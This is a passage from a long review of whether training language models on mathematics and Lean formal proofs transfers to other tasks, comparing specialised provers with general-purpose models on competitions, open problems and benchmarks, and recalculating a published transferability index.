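Here d(G) is the number of operators in the goal, such as "and", "for all" or a function on lists. d̄ is a smoothed maximum of the lemmas' own counts and is never below the largest of them. In the researchers' example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, so the score is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. The score is zero unless Lean confirms that the lemmas together imply the goal and a random search finds no counterexample to any of them. Without these checks, the model could earn a high score by proposing short lemmas that are irrelevant or false.

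This is a good example of a method transferring. Mathematical provers already broke theorems into lemmas and learned from whether Lean accepted their proofs. Li and colleagues applied those ideas to programs, with new data and a new reward. They started from Qwen3-8B rather than a mathematical prover, so their result doesn't show whether a prover's parameters would have been a better starting point.

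By October 2026 a strong general-purpose model could do this work without any extra training. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an agent system that runs Anthropic's Fable 5. The main agent can start other agents, each with its own working memory, to work on separate lemmas. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 of these agents. EasyProver settled all 189 VERINA tasks, either proving the specification or proving that it was false. It also proved 669 of 672 formal problems from the Putnam competition.

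Ganguly and colleagues then created harder tasks. A language model solved programming puzzles in Rust, and a conventional tool translated the solutions into Lean. Proofs about such programs must deal with details that mathematicians can usually ignore. For example, calculating (a + b) / 2 is harmless with ordinary whole numbers, but if the computer stores numbers in 32 bits, a + b may be too large to fit, and the proof has to rule this out. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about these programs, given half an hour for each.

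EasyProver is strong in both mathematics and software verification, but that is not evidence that one skill produced the other. Anthropic trained Fable 5 on a wide range of material, which certainly included a lot of code and may well have included Lean proofs. Provers trained mainly on mathematics have had mixed results on software. Aristotle worked well without modification, the whole-proof models did poorly, and Goedel-Code-Prover did much better after training designed for software verification.

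### Informal reasoning

All the tests so far were run in Lean. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to informal reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, to find counterexamples to false statements, and checked its answers with Python programs rather than Lean.

The researchers made their false statements by dropping one assumption from a true theorem. For example, it is true that every even number greater than 2 is composite, but the statement becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. The Python program checks that the proposed example satisfies the remaining assumptions and makes the conclusion false. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such problems and then through reinforcement learning on about 3,500.

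SFT did little to improve the model's ability to find counterexamples, the skill it was meant to teach. In the main run, the model found counterexamples for 30 per cent of new problems before SFT and 35 per cent after, a difference within the margin of error. After RL, it found them for close to 50 per cent. The table shows the model's percentage scores on other tests, averaged over four training runs. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH-500 of competition problems.

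| Test | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83 | 82 | 88 |
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 |
| College mathematics | 34 | 54 | 72 |
| Recognising true theorems | 27 | 0 | 66 |

Zouak and colleagues conclude that the transfer came from RL and not from imitation. They rely mainly on GSM8K, where SFT brought no gain and RL brought about five points. On MATH-500 and college mathematics, scores rose a great deal after SFT alone. The researchers attribute part of the rise on MATH-500 to format, because the original model often failed to present its answer in the required way. They prefer GSM8K as evidence because the original model already handled the format there. This is reasonable, but it means that a strong claim depends on a small gain on one benchmark. They also did not test RL without SFT before it, so the gain from RL might have depended on the earlier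 SFT.

The last row of the table shows that training can do harm. Every statement in the training set was false, and after SFT the model tried to refute everything. When asked whether theorems were true, it called 70 per cent of the true ones false. RL repaired this without adding any true theorems, but the result depended on the reward. In the version shown in the table, a failed counterexample and an admission that there was none both scored zero, so the model lost nothing by abstaining when it could not find one. A second version gave partial credit for examples that satisfied the assumptions but did not refute the conclusion. The model found counterexamples about equally often with either reward, but with partial credit it recognised only 33 per cent of true theorems. AlphaProof's training was less one-sided because it tried both to prove and to disprove its statements.

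Symbolic checking can therefore improve informal mathematics, at least in one small model. All four outside benchmarks in the study were mathematical, so the experiments provide no evidence about conversation, medicine or writing, and almost none about whether training with Lean helps or harms ordinary language tasks in general.

### Reliable reasoning in general

Harmonic and Axiom, the companies behind Aristotle and AxiomProver, have promoted formal mathematics as a route to reliable reasoning in general. The claim is most plausible where people can state their requirements in Lean. Lean's kernel checks a proof about a program as strictly as a proof about prime numbers, and Aristotle's results show that a system built for mathematics can find many proofs about programs.

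But a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. In their main audit, Sosso and colleagues used newer agents to examine all 161 specifications in CLEVER and found apparent errors in 80 of them. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted them all. Fifteen of the specifications said "P and Q" where they should have said "if P then Q". An omission can be just as serious. If someone left the last line out of `larger_spec`, a program that returned a + b would satisfy the specification, and Lean would accept the proof. Claude Code proved a program correct for 34 of the entries that the audit had marked as flawed. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk in mathematics. Someone has to understand what the statement was meant to express, which requires informal reasoning.

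The more ambitious claim is that practice with formal proofs makes a model reason better even where it has no checker. The results on new definitions count against this, at least for the whole-proof models, which lost much of their ability when the definitions changed but the language and the mathematics stayed the same. The claim might still hold for Aristotle and AxiomProver, which are more capable systems. Harmonic or Axiom could test it by giving a language model the same legal, medical and everyday questions before and after training it on formal proofs, with no access to Lean in either case.

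## General-purpose models and specialised provers on the same problems

A competition gives every system the same problems, which removes one of the main difficulties in comparing specialised provers with general-purpose models. The systems may still differ in budget, outside help and who marks their work. A few recent experiments control for some of these differences, and one includes AlphaProof.

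### The IMO in 2025 and 2026

After 2024, Google DeepMind moved away from hand-translated problems and searches lasting days. At the 2025 IMO it used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model set to reason for longer than usual. The model read the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in prose within the contestants' time limit, and solved five of the six problems. IMO coordinators certified the result as gold level.

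OpenAI's model solved Problems 1 to 5, which was enough for gold in 2025, and produced no solution to Problem 6. OpenAI organised the marking itself. Three former medallists marked each proof independently and finalised a score only when they all agreed. The company published the proofs so other mathematicians could check them, but the result lacks the official standing of Google's. Harmonic's Aristotle also reached gold level that year, with proofs written in Lean, whose kernel checked them.

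Most general-purpose models fell far short of gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports an evaluation by MathArena, a platform for testing models in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 13 points out of 42, when bronze required 19. Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's own o3 did worse, even though the testers selected from 32 candidate answers. OpenAI's gold-medal model used new training techniques and reasoned for much longer. According to Noam Brown of OpenAI, it thought for hours, while o1, an earlier reasoning model, thought for seconds. The 2025 exam may also have been easier than usual. By one set of difficulty ratings, it was the first in twenty years with five problems of moderate difficulty or less.

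A year later, models that anyone could pay to use were solving every IMO problem in Lean. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put general-purpose models in a simple agent loop of the same name. The model edits a Lean file, receives Lean's errors after every edit and can search Mathlib at any point. When it submits a proof, a separate checker confirms that the proof establishes the original statement without extra assumptions. If the check fails, a summary of the lessons so far goes into the next round. The researchers do not prescribe how to plan the proof or divide it into lemmas.

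The h1 runs used Axiom's Lean versions of the six 2026 problems. Two general-purpose models each solved all six, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about $8 per problem and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $54. AxiomProver, a leading specialised prover, also solved all six, at an unreported cost. Nobody marked these proofs as exam scripts. The h1 runs had no time limit and started from formal statements, so they are not equivalent to a perfect score in the competition.

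### The 2025 Putnam

Aristotle solved ten of the twelve problems on the 2025 Putnam paper, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve. Lean checked the proofs, so the scores do not rely on a grader's judgement. However, the systems had generous limits, and several spent longer on a single problem than the six hours students get for the whole paper.

Numina-Lean-Agent is the most informative of the four because Claude Opus 4.5, the general-purpose model behind it, had no further training for the task. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Numina-Lean-Agent* that the agent solved four problems with only its Lean tools, and eleven once the researchers added an informal prover. This prover uses one copy of Gemini 3 Pro to write a proof in prose and another to look for errors, for up to twenty rounds, until the proof passes three separate checks.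 Claude can then work from the prose proof when it writes the Lean proof.

The increase from four to eleven suggests that Claude had more trouble finding the arguments than writing them in Lean, though some of the gain may come from having a second model. The remaining problem, A5, depends on showing that permutations whose entries alternately rise and fall are the most numerous of a certain kind. The system kept getting stuck on this lemma, so the researchers gave it to a separate agent, which started from a hint written by GPT-5.2. They allowed about $1,000 for A5, compared with $50 for most problems. A5 took the system 34 hours, compared with less than nine for AxiomProver.

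Much of this help was unnecessary with a different general-purpose model. In h1, GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems by itself for $565 in total, including $81.52 for A5, compared with Numina-Lean-Agent's budget of about $1,800. Moalla and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.5 alone in h1, where it solved seven problems, compared with the four it solved in Numina's system without the informal prover. They chose these two models because both were too old to have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

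### The four agents of AlphaProof Nexus

The closest thing to a controlled experiment comes from Google DeepMind. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes Lean proofs. The team built four agents around this same general-purpose model.

| Agent | What it adds to Gemini 3.1 Pro and feedback from Lean |
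|---|---|
| A (basic) | nothing |
| B | AlphaProof, to fill gaps in a proof |
| C | a shared, ranked collection of unfinished proofs |
| D (full) | AlphaProof and the shared collection |

Agent A begins with a theorem that has `sorry` in place of its proof. The model reasons about the problem and edits the file, and Lean returns any errors. If the proof still has gaps at the end of a session, the model adds a comment on its findings, and the next session starts from the edited file. Several copies can run in parallel, but they don't share information.

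Agent B can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which may return a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that the plan depends on something false.

Agent C needs a way to choose between unfinished proofs, and Lean gives no partial marks. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven unfinished proofs at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The program converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. To decide which proof to work on next, it picks the one with the highest value of

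q + c × √V / (v + 1).

Here q is the proof's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the program has picked that proof, and V is the total number of picks. The constant c is 0.2. As in AlphaZero's search, the second term makes the program more likely to try options it has rarely picked.

The researchers used agent D for their main search. It attempted 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Experts on the team checked that the nine Lean statements matched the original questions, and the 44 conjectures also went through manual review.

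Erdős problem 125 illustrates the difficulty of these problems. Let A be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the corresponding set in base 4. A begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and B begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large. Agent D proved that they do not, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. In one session on this problem, AlphaProof filled every gap in the proof except one. Gemini split that gap into three smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved what remained.

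### What AlphaProof added

The team later ran all four agents on the nine Erdős problems that agent D had solved. Agent A also solved all nine, which surprised the researchers. They had chosen agent D because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when they planned the work, and they think the language models have improved a great deal since.

The full agent was still useful for the hardest problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues give detailed costs for six of the problems. On two of them, 125 and 138, agent D was two to five times cheaper than the agents without the shared collection. On the other four, it was only about half as cost-efficient. Agents A and B did about equally well on four of the six, and AlphaProof made agent B more efficient on the other two. AlphaProof's running cost, about $60 per problem, did not change the overall comparison.

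The researchers also tested AlphaProof alone and versions of agent A with smaller Gemini models, and none of these solved any of the nine problems. A strong general-purpose model was therefore essential to these results, while AlphaProof helped on some problems. In 2024, by contrast, AlphaProof supplied three of DeepMind's four IMO proofs.

AlphaProof ran in its ordinary search mode, without the test-time RL that had raised its scores on competition problems, so the test may understate what it can do with a large compute budget. The nine problems were the ones agent D had already solved. The team did not run agent A on the other 344, so agent A's success rate on the full set could be lower or higher than agent D's.

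The overall success rate was low, at nine out of 353 problems (2.5 per cent), and the cost of a few hundred dollars for each solved problem excludes the money spent on failures. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares the result with an earlier warning from Terence Tao, who put AI's success rate on Erdős problems at one or two per cent, mostly on the easier ones. In a sample of failed attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues often found that the agent had moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma. In other cases it relied on nonexistent theorems that it claimed were in the literature. Lean prevented both kinds of attempt from counting as proofs.

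### Simple agents on the same open problems

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose models on the same 492 OEIS conjectures. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies progress in AI. His deliberately basic agent gives a model a command line, a text editor, a display of the remaining budget, Lean and ordinary mathematical software. The model may prove or disprove each conjecture.

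| System | Resolved, of 492 | Average cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple agent | 147 (30%) | $10 |
| GPT-5.5, simple agent | 26% | $6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, simple agent | 22% | $9 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, agent D | 44 (9%) | about $10 |

Each model had up to $50 to spend on a conjecture. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of 100 randomly sampled conjectures. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not help, and neither did a more elaborate agent that could delegate work and keep notes.

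The simple agent resolved more than three times as many conjectures as Nexus, but the comparison is imperfect. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of the gap may reflect a better general-purpose model. Successes were also counted differently. The 44 from Nexus had passed a manual review, while Adamczewski did not check the translations and thinks some are probably wrong. Mistranslated conjectures tend to be easier to resolve. For example, Moalla and colleagues report that h1 found a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in 2003, because the translation lacked one of the assumptions.

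Most of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians. For 47 per cent of them, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of the conjectures. The results show that general-purpose models can settle open questions cheaply, but many of these questions may have stayed open because few people had tried them.

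Moalla and colleagues removed the difference in models by running h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model used in Nexus, on the six Erdős problems for which Tsoukalas and colleagues had given detailed results. The table covers five of the six.

| System, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solve rate | Average cost when successful |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Nexus agent A, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
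| Nexus agent D | 76% | $317 |

The missing problem is 125, which agent D solved. All sixteen of h1's attempts at it ended when Lean timed out. Leaving it out makes h1 look better, although there is a technical reason, since a system with no successes has no average cost per success. The sensible reading is that the simple loop was cheaper on most of these problems and the full agent was better on the hardest, as DeepMind's own researchers also found.

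Comparisons with specialised models are more one-sided on problems that mathematicians have already solved. AlphaProof had solved 50 of a sample of 100 research conjectures with known answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general-purpose model, matched this in h1 with an estimated cost limit of less than $0.30 per problem. It solved 64 with a limit of $4.89, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at doctoral level or beyond, Leanstral 1.5, which Mistral built for work in Lean, had solved 34. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 in h1, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90. The general-purpose models' training data may have included informal proofs of some of these results, and Moalla and colleagues cannot measure how much that helped.

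The software around the model also has a large effect. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while another simple loop solved 18. The other loop had the model write a complete new proof after each round of feedback, while h1 let it make small changes. On FATE-X, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 problems in Claude Code, 73 in Claude Code with h1's instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself. A gap of ten or twenty problems between a specialist and a general-purpose model could therefore come from the software alone.

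Both Adamczewski and Moalla and colleagues relate their results to the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which make good use of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Both sets of experiments support this for the design of agents. They provide much less evidence about training, because the general-purpose models had already learned a great deal of mathematics before the researchers ran them in a simple loop.

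### A specialised model as a helper

Some of the best evidence for specialised training comes from a slightly different task, translating a theorem and its proof from prose into Lean. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, trained Leanstral 1.5 further and used a search program to improve the software around it. They tested the resulting system, AIProver, on LoCoBench-Val, a set of 771 theorems with prose proofs. In this task the system is given an argument, whereas on the Erdős problems it would have to find one.

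The researchers then gave two general coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, access to AIProver. Each agent planned the work and used AIProver to write the Lean code and search for proofs. The researchers also tested the agents with two other Lean packages in place of AIProver. The table shows the percentage of items that each combination translated correctly and completely at least once in four attempts.

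| Helper | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 34.1 |
| OpenGauss | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 72.5 | 44.5 |
| AIProver | 79.8 | 62.4 |

These are large gains, and Claude Code with AIProver also cost less per attempt ($1.55) than Numina-Lean-Agent ($2.03). A specialised prover can evidently still improve the results of a very capable general-purpose model. But AIProver alone scored 36.7 per cent, slightly below Claude Code alone.

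The contribution of AIProver's specialised training is harder to determine. Numina-Lean-Agent, which provides tools and instructions for Lean but no specially trained prover, raised Claude Code's score by 30.6 points, while AIProver raised it by 37.9. On the 471 items about logic, set theory and related subjects, Claude Code scored almost the same with either system, at 70.1 and 70.7 per cent. AIProver's advantage over Numina-Lean-Agent was clearer in algebra and number theory, and much larger with Codex, at about 18 points overall. The training probably helped, but better tools could explain most of Claude Code's improvement.

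The scoring also depends partly on two general-purpose language models, which judged whether each translated theorem meant the same as the original. Jana and colleagues designed both AIProver and LoCoBench, and AIProver was trained on theorems from the same collection as the test theorems. They kept the two sets separate, but AIProver still had practice with this kind of task and source material that the other helpers may not have had.

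### How general is a general-purpose model?

"General-purpose" can describe the range of tasks a model can attempt, the material it trained on or the method its developers used. Much of the argument over OpenAI's 2025 IMO model comes from confusing these meanings. Alex Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the team had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology", and credited advances in general-purpose RL and in letting the model reason for longer. His colleague Jerry Tworek said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and came from continuing to train the company's general-purpose base models.

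One sceptical reader of the announcement asked whether OpenAI had given the model no RL on proofs at all, so that its gold-level performance came entirely from transfer from other tasks. The reader doubted this, and thought the new technique might work only because proofs are fundamentally tasks with clear right answers.

Both sides could easily be correct. A developer can train a model on thousands of proofs without preparing it specifically for the IMO, using a method that also works on other tasks. Tworek's remark rules out heavy preparation for one competition but not heavy training in mathematics, and OpenAI has not published the technical details that would show whether the model had such training.

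Tworek also said that three of OpenAI's achievements that week came from the same RL system. The other two were a general agent for ChatGPT and a narrow loss to a human in a programming contest. If that is right, it is good evidence that a training method carried over from one field to another. It is weaker evidence for transfer within a single model, because The Decoder reports that the ChatGPT agent ran on an earlier version built on an older base model.

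The same doubt applies to the other general-purpose models in this comparison, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have been trained extensively on Lean. The experiments show that a system can match or beat specialised provers without being limited to Lean, but they do not rule out that its developers used specialised training data.

### OpenAI's results in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's announcements shifted from competitions to open problems. In May the company reported that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model wrote its argument in prose, without using Lean to check each step. The Decoder quotes Timothy Gowers calling the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". In August OpenAI announced results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

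Adamczewski points out that it is difficult to measure ability from announcements of this kind. The companies do not list all the problems they tried, so nobody can work out a success rate or an average cost. It is also unclear how much mathematicians guided the search.

In September OpenAI claimed to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It asks whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours to produce the result. The effort was so much larger than one attempt by one agent that it is hard to know how much to credit to the model's training.

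On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They make up 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems. The number of problems partly addresses Adamczewski's objection, since it gives an idea of how large a set the successes came from. But dividing 372 by 4,000 would not give a simple success rate, because one family can contain several results.

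OpenAI's results also include an existence proof for Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The Millennium Prize problem on that theory also requires proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero, so an existence proof alone would not solve it.

The reliability of this work depends on how each manuscript was checked. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. The Navier–Stokes paper also reportedly doesn't match its Lean code. If the two state different theorems, mathematicians would still have to check any parts of the paper that the code doesn't cover.

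Little is publicly known about how OpenAI trained the model. Jana and colleagues note that outsiders cannot use the models behind headline results like this one, so no one else can repeat the process. Outside researchers also cannot test the model on questions in medicine, law or programming to see how far its abilities extend beyond mathematics.

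## How transfer from mathematics is measured

Researchers can test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, far more thoroughly than OpenAI's unreleased model. They measure transfer by comparing a model's scores before and after training on mathematics. The result depends heavily on the starting model, the choice of tests and the formula that combines the scores. The study by Huan and colleagues is a useful example because readers can check its calculations against the published score on every test. Huan and colleagues audited more than 20 existing models, then ran the controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base.

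### Three groups of tests

Huan and colleagues used twelve tests, four in each of three groups. The mathematics group consists of MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), and OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems.

The "other reasoning" group covers science, programming, planning and medicine. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. ACPBench tests reasoning about actions and plans, and HeadQA's questions come from exams for healthcare specialists.

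The tasks in the "non-reasoning" group need little working out. In CoQA, the model holds a conversation about a passage of text. MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions, in ways a program can check, and HaluEval tests whether it can tell facts from invented claims.

### The Transferability Index and the audit

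To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index (TI). It starts from the relative gain on each test, which is the change in score divided by the score before training. A rise from 20 to 30 per cent, for example, is a relative gain of 50 per cent. For a group g of n tests,

gain(g) = (1/n) × Σ (after − before) / before

TI(g) = 100 × gain(g) / gain(mathematics).

A TI of 50 means the average relative gain in the group was half that in mathematics. Huan and colleagues count any value above zero as positive transfer.

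The paper lists the index (TI) for fifteen models, nine trained with SFT and six with RL. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models have a negative TI, and five of the six RL models have a positive one. On other reasoning tasks, 14 of the 15 models have a positive TI. The abstract's claim that most models fail to carry their gains beyond mathematics therefore holds only for non-reasoning tasks. Size also seemed to matter. Two teams released SFT models with both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and each team's larger model lost less on non-reasoning tasks.

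The audit is weak evidence about training methods because the SFT and RL models had different starting points. All six RL models started from base models. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which developers had already trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so they had more of these abilities to lose. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, and SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, finished with almost the same IFEval score, 47.7 and 48.4 per cent. But OpenThinker2-7B started at 80.0 and SimpleRL-7B at 47.4, so the index shows a large loss for OpenThinker2-7B and a small gain for SimpleRL-7B.

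RL might not have preserved the higher score either. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the RL model with the highest starting score on IFEval, fell from 83.8 to 59.8. But that starting score is suspicious, because the instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored only 79.1.

The models' training data also differed. The two General-Reasoner models, one trained with SFT and one with RL, learned from 232,000 examples that included chemistry and business, so their gains outside mathematics are not evidence of transfer from mathematics.

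### The controlled experiment

The experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base removes most of these differences. Huan and colleagues collected 47,000 mathematics problems, the easier ones from one public dataset and the harder ones from another. The teacher model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions for SFT in two ways: in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and in a mode where it answers more directly. The researchers trained one SFT model on each kind of solution.

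The RL model was trained with GRPO, a common method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. If four were correct, training made those four more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 were correct or all were wrong, the model learned nothing from the comparison.

RL and SFT each went through the problems about one and a half times, but the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was fifty times higher for SFT. Although developers often use lower rates for RL, the gap makes it hard to tell how much of any damage came from imitation and how much from larger steps.

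The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
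| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all twelve tests, but by less than a point on IFEval. The thinking SFT model came close to it on three of the four mathematics tests but lost between 8 and 33 points on every non-reasoning test. The non-thinking SFT model learned much less mathematics and also declined on all four non-reasoning tests, though only slightly on MC-TACO.

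### Working out the index

The RL model's score on AIME 2024 rose by 42.7 points from a base of 13.0, a relative gain of 328 per cent. Its relative gains on the other three mathematics tests were 309, 45 and 21 per cent, so the average across all four was 175.9 per cent. On the non-reasoning tests, in the order of the table, the relative gains were 182, 9, 1 and 14 per cent, an average of 51.6 per cent. Dividing 51.6 by 175.9 and multiplying by 100 gives a TI of 29.3.

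Most of that figure comes from CoQA, where the base model's low score makes any improvement large in relative terms. Without CoQA, the average gain on the non-reasoning tests falls to 8.2 per cent and the TI to 4.6. ACPBench has a similar effect in the "other reasoning" group. The next table compares the TI values that Huan and colleagues reported in July 2025 with values calculated from their separate scores. The last column leaves out ACPBench for "other reasoning" and CoQA for non-reasoning.

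| Model and group | Published TI | Recalculated TI | Without one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, other reasoning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT thinking, other reasoning | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT non-thinking, other reasoning | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |
| RL, non-reasoning | 29.3 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| SFT thinking, non-reasoning | −41.2 | −41.2 | −37.4 |
| SFT non-thinking, non-reasoning | −250.2 | −250.3 | −246.7 |

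On other reasoning, the recalculated index puts thinking SFT slightly ahead of RL, which reverses the published order. The published 68.6 is also the thinking model's score on ACPBench, so someone may have copied the wrong number. Huan and colleagues give the RL model's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0. This mistake does not affect their comparison with SFT, because the average lead they report, 5.1 points, matches the separate scores. A more important discrepancy in the audit is the General-Reasoner RL model's TI on non-reasoning tasks, which was published as 38.9 but is −6.5 when calculated from the separate scores.

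The index also gives odd results when a model learns little mathematics, because the gain in mathematics is the denominator. The two SFT models had almost the same average relative gain on other reasoning, about 134 per cent. The thinking model gained 157 per cent in mathematics and the non-thinking model 18 per cent, so the thinking model has a TI of 85.7 and the non-thinking model 741.5. A developer could raise a model's TI by teaching it less mathematics. On non-reasoning tasks, the small denominator makes the non-thinking model's TI six times as bad as the thinking model's, even though it lost 17 points on average and the thinking model lost 25.

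The highest non-reasoning TI in the audit, 104.5, belongs to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL. Its score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent on HaluEval, but it fell slightly on the other two non-reasoning tests, and the average across all four fell by about a tenth of a point. The base model scored zero on both AIME exams, so the relative gain on them cannot be calculated, and the published index matches an average over the other two mathematics tests alone.

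Large gains in mathematics can hide large losses elsewhere. DAPO-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, an SFT model, have nearly identical published values on non-reasoning tasks (−6.8 and −6.7), although DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 14.4 points on average and LIMO-32B lost 3.3.

Reporting the change in percentage points for each test avoids these problems. In the controlled experiment, the RL model gained an average of 26 points in mathematics, 21 on other reasoning tasks and 8 on non-reasoning tasks. Without ACPBench and CoQA, the last two averages fall to about 10 and 4. This measure also has limits, because a rise from 10 to 20 per cent may be much easier to achieve than a rise from 80 to 90. Readers can still use the separate scores to see when one test accounts for most of an average.

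### Skill and answer format

The RL model's gain on CoQA may come partly from answering in the expected form, and this probably also explains much of the change on ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions, less than random guessing would earn even with nine options. After training, all three models scored between 65 and 70, whether trained by imitation or by RL. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 64.3 in its non-thinking mode. The simplest explanation is that the base model could already answer many of the questions, and that each kind of training taught it to state its choice clearly.

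Format can also make a model appear to have lost knowledge. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The thinking SFT model scored 2.3, which suggests that most of its replies contained no answer the program could recognise. Qwen3-14B has the same parameters in both modes, yet it scored 70.7 per cent on HaluEval in non-thinking mode and 5.5 in thinking mode. On CoQA, it scored 44.1 and 2.6 respectively.

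The losses can still affect users. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt told the model to repeat a request word for word, with nothing before it, and then write a resignation email. The RL model did both. The SFT model began by discussing the instructions, kept going over the same points for more than 3,000 tokens and never produced the email. But a developer may be able to correct this behaviour with a different prompt or a little more training, whereas a model that had lost the underlying knowledge would have to learn it again.

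Long reasoning does not explain every loss. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-14B scored 81.0 per cent in thinking mode and 51.8 per cent without it. But the thinking SFT model fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent on the same test, so copying the teacher's mathematics seems to have harmed its programming ability in some other way.

A fairer experiment would start with a model that already follows the answer format. The researchers could apply RL and SFT to the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, or first briefly train the base model to answer simple questions clearly. They could also show the base model a few examples in the prompt. In every case, they should count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones. The group's Hugging Face page, Reasoning Transfer, lists three of the existing models for download, including both SFT versions, so anyone could read their replies to HaluEval and count how many contain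 a correct answer that the scoring program missed.

### Test contamination

Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions, or close copies of them, during training. The model can then repeat an answer without being able to solve similar problems. Test questions often appear on public websites, and developers collect so much pretraining text from the web that it can easily include some of them.

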